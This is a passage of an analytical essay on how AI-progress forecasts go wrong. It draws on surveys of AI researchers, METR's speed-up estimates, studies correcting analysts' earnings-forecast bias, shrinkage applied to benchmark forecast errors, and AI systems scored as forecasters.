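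Published predictions may not show whether practice taught experts anything, because they are an unrepresentative sample. People who expect human-level AI to take a century rarely publish a forecast. Surveys also reach people who would not have volunteered a date, and they produced a wider range of answers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most of the people the AI researcher Donald Michie polled in 1972 expected to wait 50 years or more. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of respondents thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never".

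Surveys of AI researchers since 2016 don't fit the observation, repeated by Müller and Bostrom (2016) in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, that predictions cluster around 25 years ahead whenever people are asked. Their own survey, from 2012 and 2013, does fit it, with a median of 2040. But if the date always stayed 25 years away, it would get a year later every year. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys it hardly changed, going from 2061 to 2060, and then it became much earlier.

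Non-experts have predicted faster AI progress than experts in one survey and slower progress in another. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, surveyed AI researchers, robotics researchers and readers of an online article about Libratus, a program that had beaten professional poker players. The readers' median date for human-level AI was 2039, far earlier than the experts'. People who click on a story about an AI victory are probably more impressed by AI than most. In the LEAP survey of 2026, which did not recruit its public sample this way, the public expected slower progress than the experts.

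### What counts as the outcome

A company reports its earnings on a known date, and nearly everyone accepts the figure as the outcome. Human-level AI has no such agreed measure. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when every occupation would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply. The averaged forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

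An occupation is made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap between the task and occupation forecasts is hard to explain as a real difference in what people expect. The gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so it was not a fluke. In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers put the automation of all occupations 122 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of a very hard job, people may have set a higher bar. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced fastest.

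Asking for a year instead of a probability also changes the answer. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median raw responses.

| Question in the 2023 survey | Median response |
|---|---|
| In how many years is there a 50% chance that machines can do every task? | 20 years |
| How likely is this within 20 years? | 30% |
| How likely is this within 40 years? | 50% |
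| In how many years is there a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation? | 70 years |
| How likely is this within 50 years? | 10% |

Respondents asked to name a year put the 50% point for tasks 20 years away, while those asked to give probabilities put it 40 years away. The dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations average over both formats. Adamczewski combined the task and occupation questions, using medians across respondents instead of means, and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski also found that people had quoted the task date far more widely than the occupation date.

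Other surveys use other definitions. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do "most human professions" as well as a typical person, a lower bar than every task. They also left out people who answered "never", 16.5% of respondents for the 90% question, so their dates are somewhat earlier than the group's views as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel only about non-physical work. Assuming such AI arrives this century, the superforecasters' median was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. In the AI Digest survey, the median was 2030 for machines that beat humans at every cognitive task.

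Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and have the same data reach very different conclusions. The paper also lists the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field.

Answers this sensitive to wording make it hard to justify correcting a date for bias. There is little sense in moving 2047 forward by five years when a different question would have produced 2073 or 2116. Changes in the answers to the same question are more informative. In 2023, even the question format that gave later dates put the 50% point for tasks 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

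Vague targets may also leave more room for bias, as they did for underwriters' analysts. A predicted date for human-level AI is vague in the way a "buy" recommendation is, and less like an earnings forecast.

Forecasters can avoid the problem by predicting measured quantities such as time horizons, but they must then connect the measurement to the milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They acknowledge that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, by estimating how long the speed-up minus one takes to double. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast, one doubling takes them to twice as fast and another to three times. This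 measure is closer to the milestone, but the speed-ups are largely self-reported, and the developers in METR's trial badly misjudged theirs.

### When the growth process changes

Extrapolation fails if whatever produced past growth changes. AI's work on its own successors could keep speeding up progress, while shortages of chips, power or training data could slow it down. To show how much this matters, the table starts from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its earlier pace, and gives the time needed for progress that would have taken three years at the old pace.

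| What happens to the pace | Time needed |
|---|---|
| It returns to the old pace at once | 36 months |
| It falls by a third after each year's worth of progress | 28.5 months |
| It stays at twice the old pace | 18 months |
| It rises by half after each year's worth of progress | 12.7 months |

In the last row, each year's worth of progress takes two-thirds as long as the one before. If that continued forever, unlimited progress would fit into 18 months, so the speedup would have to end at some point. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

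Company earnings can't show which row is right, since competition slows a company's growth but not a technology's. Analysts' habits are more relevant to how forecasters react when the process seems to change. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published forecasts from its model of AI progress. Even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. METR then published its estimate for Anthropic, guessing that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI.

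Kokotajlo and the other forecasters now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They say METR's report influenced them more than any other single source.

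Bordalo and colleagues found that analysts revise their distant forecasts too much after one striking report. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of that size, and a report like METR's would find one 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After the report, the chance should be 0.024/(0.024 + 0.096), or 20%. METR's range also includes much smaller effects.

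Lifland and colleagues have reasonable answers to this. They also used other evidence, including Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does, and several simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The 4% came from a model that they now think was wrong, so it may deserve little weight as a starting point. And people who discounted good news about AI in 2024 and 2025 mostly made forecasts that were too low. The analysts' record is a good reason to ask how far the new dates depend on a single report, but it isn't enough to reject them.

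### Errors by group

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. AI experts underestimated progress less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. All these forecasts cover one period of fast progress, when anyone inclined to exaggerate would have looked good.

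These comparisons measure each group's total error but can't separate the causes. In the table below, "measured" means someone has compared the group's own forecasts of AI, or of AI companies, with outcomes. "Inferred" means the direction of the error follows from evidence about other forecasters or from the group's circumstances. A forecast is too low if it predicts too little progress or revenue, or a date that is too late. For analysts of AI companies, the measured errors come only from forecasts about Nvidia.

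| Source of error | AI researchers | Lab staff | Superforecasters | Open crowds | Analysts of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting past growth to last | Unknown | Too high (inferred) | Unknown | Too high on some benchmarks (inferred) | Too high over five years (inferred) |
| Underestimating exponential growth | Too low (inferred) | Unknown | Too low (inferred) | Slightly too low a year ahead (inferred) | Slightly too low (inferred) |
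| Anchoring and slow revision | Too low (inferred) | Unknown | Too low (inferred) | Too low on revenue (inferred) | Too low for the next quarters (inferred) |
| Herding | Too low (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Incentives | Unknown | Too high on distant goals (inferred) | Little effect (inferred) | Little effect (inferred) | Too high a year ahead, too low just before results (inferred) |
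| Who chooses to forecast | Too high (inferred) | Too high (inferred) | Unknown | Too high (inferred) | Too high (inferred) |
| Total error | Too low on coding and mathematics (measured) | Leaders slightly too high (measured), others unknown | Too low (measured) | About right on benchmarks, too low on revenue (measured) | Too low on quarterly revenue (measured) |

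## Corrections that made forecasts more accurate

Changing the rules for analysts, hiding other people's forecasts and stating growth as a doubling time are all ways to prevent errors before anyone publishes a forecast. Statisticians can also remove predictable errors afterwards. Researchers have tried this most with company earnings, because over a million earnings forecasts with known outcomes are on record.

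### Predicting analysts' errors

An obvious way to correct analysts' forecasts is to regress their past errors on company characteristics such as size and growth, then use the result to predict their next errors. *A New Approach to Predicting Analyst Forecast Errors* (So, 2012 working paper, published 2013) showed why this can mislead. Suppose analysts forecast 10 cents a share too high for companies that their bank wants as clients, and forecast accurately for all others. If 80% of fast-growing companies are potential clients, the regression will attribute an average error of 8 cents to fast growth. Subtracting 8 cents from every fast-growing company's forecast will then correct 2 cents too little for the potential clients and 8 cents too much for the rest.

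So's method forecast earnings instead of errors. Each year So estimated how companies' earnings per share depended on nine characteristics from the year before, including earnings, dividends, asset growth and share price, then applied the same relationship to the latest characteristics to make a new forecast. The predicted error was the gap between that forecast and the analysts' consensus. In the example, the method might forecast $1.00 for both of the similar companies. If analysts forecast $1.10 for the potential client and $1.00 for the other company, So's method would subtract 10 cents from the client's forecast and leave the other unchanged.

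So's study used 51,591 yearly observations of US companies from 1980 to 2009. On average, analysts' earnings forecasts were 22 cents a share too high, while forecasts based on company characteristics were 11 cents too low. The 11-cent error was not statistically significant, but it was half the size of the analysts' error, so it would be generous to call those forecasts unbiased.

The predicted errors were still useful. When the characteristics implied higher earnings than the consensus forecast, actual earnings tended to beat the consensus, and analysts tended to raise their forecasts before the announcement. Investors had apparently not made the correction themselves. Shares in the fifth of companies whose forecasts looked most pessimistic returned 5.8 percentage points a year more than shares in the fifth whose forecasts looked most optimistic, and they returned more in 22 of the 30 years.

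So's forecasts from company characteristics could not replace the analysts', though. Their correlation with actual earnings was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the analysts'. An analyst may forecast $1.10 because the company has just won a large contract, and a method that uses only last year's accounts will wrongly treat that forecast as optimistic. When So used both forecasts to predict earnings, each improved the prediction, and the analysts' forecast deserved more weight.

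### A model that uses the analysts' forecasts

Van Binsbergen and colleagues built their unbiased benchmark with a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, and included the analysts' forecasts among its inputs. Each tree sorts companies into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, then forecasts a company's outcome as the average for its group. In their example, the first question is about past earnings and separates a group that goes on to earn an average of 6 cents a share from one that earns 73 cents. Later questions divide each group further.

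A single tree with many questions will fit chance patterns in the data. The forest therefore averages 2,000 trees, each grown on a random 1% of the observations, so that many of their mistakes cancel. The inputs were 67 financial ratios, past earnings, share prices, economic statistics and the analysts' forecasts. The analysts' forecasts were the most important input, ahead of past earnings and the share price. Van Binsbergen and colleagues refitted the forest on the most recent one or two years of data, so every forecast from 1986 to 2019 used only information available at the time.

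| Forecast horizon | Average outcome per share | Analysts' average error | Forest's average error | Cut in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $0.29 | −$0.028 | $0.000 | 6% |
| Two quarters | $0.32 | −$0.053 | +$0.001 | 8% |
| Three quarters | $0.34 | −$0.072 | −$0.002 | 8% |
| One year | $1.17 | −$0.154 | −$0.027 | 2% |
| Two years | $1.39 | −$0.384 | +$0.004 | 6% |

The analysts' bias grew with each longer horizon, though part of the jump from quarterly to yearly forecasts is because a year's earnings are larger than a quarter's. As a share of actual earnings, the bias was 10%, 16% and 21% at the three quarterly horizons, 13% at one year and 28% at two. The share was probably lower at one year because analysts made some of those forecasts after the company had reported part of the year's earnings.

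The forest removed nearly all the bias but barely reduced the squared error. In the two-year forecasts, the analysts' average error of 38 cents contributed about 0.15 (0.384²) to a mean squared error of 2.01. Subtracting that average from every forecast, had it been known in advance, would have removed only 7% of the squared error. Most of the rest came from events that analysts could not foresee and that could not be predicted from accounts.

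Van Binsbergen and colleagues criticized So's method for using characteristics that earlier researchers had picked because they were known to predict earnings and returns, which gives a "forecast" for 1985 the benefit of hindsight. Van Binsbergen and colleagues also found that most, if not all, of the method's ability to predict share returns disappeared after the 2000s, whereas the forest's remained fairly stable. When companies were ranked by how inflated the forest estimated their forecasts to be, shares in the top fifth returned about 1.5 percentage points a month less than shares in the bottom fifth.

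So's method may still predict analysts' errors. Investors may have learned to allow for the errors, which would remove the profit but not the errors. The forest's lasting success is some evidence against that explanation, although investors would have found a forest harder to copy than a regression with nine variables.

### Bias, noise and what analysts know

A correction for bias leaves noise untouched. De Silva and Thesmar (2021), in *Noise in Expectations*, measured both, along with a third quantity, the value of what analysts know and the public data do not contain. They compared analysts with statistical forecasts and split the difference in mean squared error (MSE) into three parts:

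$$\text{MSE}_{\text{analyst}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{machine}} = \text{bias} + \text{noise} - \text{information advantage}$$

Here bias means the average squared difference between how analysts use public data and the best use of it. Noise and private knowledge are harder to tell apart because both make an analyst's forecast depart from what the public data imply, but only private knowledge is related to the outcome. Suppose that when an analyst's forecast is 10 cents higher than the public data imply, earnings turn out 6 cents higher than the data imply, on average. Then about 60% of the variation in those departures is knowledge and 40% is noise, and the best correction keeps 60% of each departure.

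The table gives mean squared errors as a percentage of average squared earnings. "Best machine" and "best combination" are the most accurate of seven methods at each horizon. Their errors slightly overstate the accuracy a forecaster could have expected, because nobody knew in advance which method would be best.

| Years ahead | Analysts | No change in earnings | So's method | Best machine | Best combination of machine and analysts |
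|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 20.1 | 21.9 | 15.6 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 36.7 | 34.9 | 31.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| 3 | 42.4 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 25.1 | 24.3 |

Analysts were much more accurate than any machine forecast one year ahead, but less accurate three years ahead than a forecast of no change in earnings. So's method did worse than the no-change forecast at one year and better than the analysts at two and three. Van Binsbergen and colleagues' conclusion that linear models are inferior to analysts therefore depends on the horizon.

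Combining the analysts' forecasts with the machine's data cut the squared error by about 13% at one year, 34% at two and 43% at three. These reductions are several times as large as those in van Binsbergen and colleagues' study. Part of the difference may come from how the two studies treated extreme earnings, since a few extreme values can greatly change squared error. De Silva and Thesmar also used only forecasts from the 45 days after an annual report, when analysts have the least information.

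Bias and noise grew steadily with the forecast horizon. At three years, bias was more than twice as large as the information advantage, and noise was about 1.5 times as large. Averaging more analysts' forecasts reduced the noise but never eliminated it, so some of the noise must be common to many analysts. The information advantage did not shrink with the horizon in the working paper but shrank rapidly in the published version, so this finding depends on the method.

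De Silva and Thesmar use a model to explain why bias and noise grow. In the model, analysts fall back on a default guess when the outcome is hard to predict. The default stays close to the company's latest earnings but varies randomly between analysts. The further ahead analysts look, the more they rely on it.

Noise also pushes the slope of the revision test below zero, even if forecasters use all news correctly. If genuine news typically moves a growth forecast by 10 points, and each forecast has an independent random error of 8.7 points, the slope is

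$$-\frac{8.7^2}{10^2 + 8.7^2 + 8.7^2} \approx -0.3$$

Bordalo and colleagues found this slope for long-term growth forecasts. An error of 8.7 points is large for a consensus, so noise is unlikely to explain their whole result. Undoing 30% of each revision reduces the error whether the cause is overreaction or noise.

### Machines that overreact

Replacing people with algorithms does not remove these patterns. Frank, Gao and Yang (2023), in *Behavioral Machine Learning?*, applied the test for overreaction to machine forecasts of US companies' earnings from 1994 to 2018. Forecasts from neural networks, methods based on decision trees and ChatGPT all overreacted to news, though less than the analysts' did.

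Algorithms make predictable errors even though they have no emotions or career worries. Frank and colleagues simulated a market with different mixtures of rational and overreacting analysts, and concluded that the main source was probably the training data, which reflect the behaviour of people who overreact. The second cause is regularization, which limits how strongly an algorithm responds to each signal so that it does not fit random patterns in the data. This makes forecasts less noisy but leaves a predictable error.

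Adjusting the algorithm reduced its overreaction but made its forecasts less accurate. A slightly biased forecast can easily be more accurate than an unbiased one with more noise. Forecasters who want accuracy should therefore judge a correction by the total error that remains, even if some of it is bias.

Frank and colleagues also looked up the education and skills of 858 analysts. The 173 with technical training, such as a degree that included advanced statistics, overreacted much less than the rest. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because the technically trained analysts cover companies that are easier to forecast.

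Analysts and machines also seem to have different strengths. Sean Cao and three co-authors reported in 2024 that an AI model beat most analysts at predicting share returns. The analysts did better on companies that had many intangible assets or were in financial distress, and the model did better when there was a lot of public information to digest. Combining the two led to far fewer extreme errors.

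### Weighting forecasters by their records

A simple average of forecasts ignores differences in skill. If two forecasters make independent errors, typically of 10 and 20 points, their simple average is typically off by 11.2 points, which is worse than the better forecaster alone. Weighting them in inverse proportion to their squared errors, 80% for the better forecaster and 20% for the other, reduces the error to 8.9 points. But if a short track record leads someone to reverse the weights, the error rises to 16.1 points. Weighting by past accuracy therefore helps only when track records are long and differences in skill persist.

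Researchers have repeatedly found that analysts who were more accurate in the past tend to stay more accurate. Much of the benefit of knowing an analyst's record may come from correcting that analyst's bias, which is simpler than ranking analysts by accuracy. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018) reports that most of its improvement in earnings forecasts came from correcting bias, and that analysts' individual biases were significantly larger than the bias they shared.

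If one analyst's forecasts are usually 10 cents too high and another's are usually 4 cents too low, their average is 3 cents too high for a company that both cover, and subtracting 3 cents corrects it. The same adjustment fails for a company that only one of them covers. Correcting each analyst separately works in every case, provided that each has published enough forecasts to show their usual error.

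A forecaster's record can also be used to judge how far to trust their stated confidence. According to the magazine Resources, some experts' 90% ranges contain the true value less than 10% of the time, while others' ranges are reliable. The article recommends combining experts' whole ranges, not just their best guesses, and giving more weight to experts whose past ranges were accurate, so that overconfident experts don't gain influence by giving narrow ranges.

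Few track records are available for weighting AI forecasters this way. The AI Digest survey for 2025 had 421 participants but only a handful of scored questions, so luck must have helped some of those near the top.

### Training and teams

The largest test of methods for improving people's forecasts was a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five research teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill someone in 2013. The organizers chose questions that would take between a month and a year to resolve, and for which a reasonable probability lay between 10% and 90%.

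They scored the answers with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. The original form counts both possible answers, so someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.3² for "yes" and 0.3² for "no", or 0.18 in total. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5.

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won IARPA's forecasting tournament. Its researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions to measure what each method added. Less than an hour of training, which covered base rates and averaging several estimates, improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. Forecasters who worked in teams were about 23% more accurate than those who worked alone. Each year the project also grouped its best forecasters, the original superforecasters,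 into teams. Around 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, so their records were due mostly to skill and partly to luck.

The project went further than averaging. If ten people each have a different reason to think an event likely, and each says 70%, their combined evidence justifies a probability above 70%. The researchers therefore pushed the crowd's average away from 50%:

$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

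With $a = 2$, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The adjustment assumes that people hold different evidence. If ten people have all read the same METR report, they share one piece of evidence, and the average should stay at 70%. Applying the formula to forecasts of AI progress could easily make them overconfident.

Like De Silva and Thesmar, who cite it, a study by Ville Satopää, Tetlock, Mellers and a colleague splits forecast errors into bias, information and noise. Good forecasters consistently stood out by making less noisy forecasts. This may be why superforecasters did badly on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament on existential risk, where they gave an average probability of 9.7% to four things that happened. Less noise does not help if everybody's starting point is too low. Forecasting politics a few months ahead also provides no practice in extrapolating growth.

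### Better questions for technology experts

Experts forecast the costs of energy technologies less accurately than simple trend formulas did, mostly because their ranges were too narrow and their cost estimates too high. One proposal for improving how experts are questioned is to go back and forth between specialists in the technology and people who understand policy and markets, since specialists may overlook the forces that determine whether people buy the product. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on political, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. Wider ranges help correct overconfidence, but the pilot did not show that the forecasts became more accurate.

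*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) describes another approach, in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customizing, instead of estimating its costs. Researchers then look up the experience rates (how much costs fell with each doubling of production) of existing technologies with similar ratings. Solar panels are simple and the same everywhere, and one estimate of their experience rate is 34%. Nuclear plants are complex, and their costs rose in the United States, where builders adapted them to each site.

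The method relies on experts to describe what they can see today and uses data to extrapolate. In 2024 Katrin Sievert and two co-authors checked it against the cost histories of onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. The projected ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83% to 100%.

That is encouraging, but a range can overlap with the outcome simply because it is wide. The check also covered only three technologies, and experts who rate solar panels now already know that the panels became a cheap standard product. Measuring how much the method improves forecasts will require ratings of technologies whose future is still unknown.

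In 2024 the International Energy Agency, relying on experts' cost estimates, projected that the cost of geothermal power, which uses heat from underground, could fall by up to 80% by 2035. Mueller and colleagues collected data on all 514 geothermal plants built since 1950, with costs for 206 of them, and found that costs had risen by about 20% with each doubling of capacity (90% interval: about 3% to 41%). Developers had used the best sites first, and crews could apply little of what they learned in one place to another. In the United States, where the geology is more uniform and the oil industry supplies skilled drillers, costs fell by 18% with each doubling.

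The optimism is about newer designs, which fracture the rock or circulate fluid through sealed wells and so depend less on finding natural hot water. Eleven experts rated the designs from 1 to 6, and Mueller and colleagues converted the ratings to a range from 1 to 3.

| Design | Complexity | Need for customization |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Fractured rock | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Sealed wells | 2.4 | 2.2 |

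The new designs need slightly less customization than conventional plants but are more complex, so Mueller and colleagues expect similar experience rates for both. That makes a rapid worldwide fall in costs unlikely. An 80% fall would take about four doublings of capacity at solar's experience rate, but about eight, or more than 250-fold growth, at the US geothermal rate. The first few doublings may come quickly because the new designs start from almost no capacity. Neither forecast can be scored until the 2030s.

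AI forecasters could adapt the method by asking researchers whether a computer can check an industry's work and how much that work differs from one customer to the next, rather than when AI will transform the industry. They could then compare the answers with those for fields that have a measured trend. At first, nearly all the comparisons would come from coding and mathematics, which would limit what the exercise could show about other fields.

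### A correction for AI benchmarks

The AI Digest survey gives enough numbers to try a correction. Four of its benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025 were in percentage points. The errors (actual score minus forecast) were −7.1 for SWE-bench Verified, +20 for Cybench, +12.6 for OSWorld and +0.7 for FrontierMath, so the forecasts were too low by 6.6 points on average. It is unclear whether adding 6.6 points to every benchmark forecast in the next survey would make those forecasts more accurate.

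The four errors have a standard deviation of 12.1 points, so the standard error of their average is 12.1/√4, or about 6. The average error of 6.6 points is barely more than one standard error from zero, so four unbiased forecasts could easily have produced it. Adding the full 6.6 points would treat a lot of luck as bias. Ignoring the errors would also be wrong, because forecasts have been too low on several earlier benchmarks.

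The usual compromise is to apply only part of the average error, a method called shrinkage. The fraction to apply is

$$k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the average and $\tau$ is the size of lasting bias that the forecaster thought typical before seeing the errors. If lasting biases in such surveys are typically about 6 points, $k$ is about one half and the correction is 3.3 points. A forecaster who thinks 3 points more typical should add 1.3, and one who thinks 12 points typical should add 5.2.

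Even if the assumption of 6 points is right, the half correction would only reduce the next forecast's typical error from 13.5 points to 12.8. A full correction would do no better than no correction. As with company earnings, most of the error comes from surprises specific to each case.

This calculation also treats the four benchmarks as independent. In fact the same new models set the records on all of them, so one unusually good year for AI could raise every score at once. The spread between the four errors reveals nothing about that shared surprise, as with forecasters who share an error. If the errors have a correlation $r$, the standard error becomes

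$$s = \sqrt{\frac{v}{4} + \frac{r}{1-r}\,v}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the four errors around their average, here 146. The first term is the luck specific to each benchmark, which averaging reduces. The second is the shared surprise, which would stay the same with forty benchmarks.

| Correlation between errors | Standard error of the average | Correction if lasting bias is typically 6 points |
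|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | +3.3 |
| 0.2 | 8.5 | +2.2 |
| 0.5 | 13.5 | +1.1 |

Four errors are too few to estimate the correlation, so the forecaster has to guess it. The correlation seems likely to be well above zero for benchmarks that all reward coding and step-by-step reasoning.

Steinhardt's 2021 contest allows a rough test of such corrections. Its forecasts were 37 points too low on MATH and 11 too low on MMLU, an average of 24. Adding 24 points to each of the four later AI Digest forecasts, capped at 100%, would have raised the typical error from 12.3 points to 16.2. Adding half as much would have cut it slightly, to 11.8. The forecasters were different people and four benchmarks is a small sample, but the result makes sense because forecasters in the later survey knew about the earlier surprises and had already adjusted.

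Percentage points also work poorly near the top of the scale, because adding 3.3 points to a forecast of 98% gives more than 100%. Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, avoid this problem. The average error in log-odds is +0.27, with a standard error of 0.34. This is weaker evidence of bias than the average in percentage points, because the miss on SWE-bench Verified counts for more. Adding half of the average error to a forecast's log-odds moves 60% to about 63% and 95% to 95.6%.

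The survey includes only one forecast error for AI companies' revenue, of 0.93 doublings. A correction would rest on that one observation, so a forecaster would do better to fix the causes of the error by checking the starting figure and the assumed growth rate.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts cheaply enough to answer thousands of questions a day. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores them on questions about future events, so that no model can have read the answers during training. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and others ask how published statistics will change.

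In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. Many models had overtaken members of the public, who had still done better than the models a year earlier. Extending the trend linearly, the institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. On Metaculus, teams of professional forecasters beat the best bots in every quarterly contest from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Models have improved greatly since then, so those results are a poor guide to current systems.

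High scores on such questions can overstate a model's forecasting ability. If a question comes from a prediction market, a model that knows the market price can score well by repeating it. Its forecast is then accurate but adds nothing to an average that already includes the market, as with the Estimize users who looked at the crowd's figure first. Most of the questions also resolve within months, so they test the kind of forecasting that is easiest to learn through practice.

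An AI forecast can be less accurate than a human forecast and still improve it when the two are combined. In de Silva and Thesmar's study of company earnings, machine forecasts were less accurate than analysts' forecasts one year ahead, but combining the two was more accurate than using the analysts' forecasts alone. AI forecasts of AI progress could help in the same way if their errors differ from people's. Running one model a hundred times won't provide different errors, because every run shares the model's mistakes. Models from different companies may also share mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text.

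Language models can also start from old figures, because their training data end on some date and a model that does not search for newer information will treat the last figure it read as current. A six-month lag hardly matters for a quantity that grows 1.4% a year, such as world energy demand, but for time horizons growing tenfold a year it makes the starting figure too low by a factor of about 3.2. Giving the model the latest measurement and its date removes that part of the error before any statistical correction.
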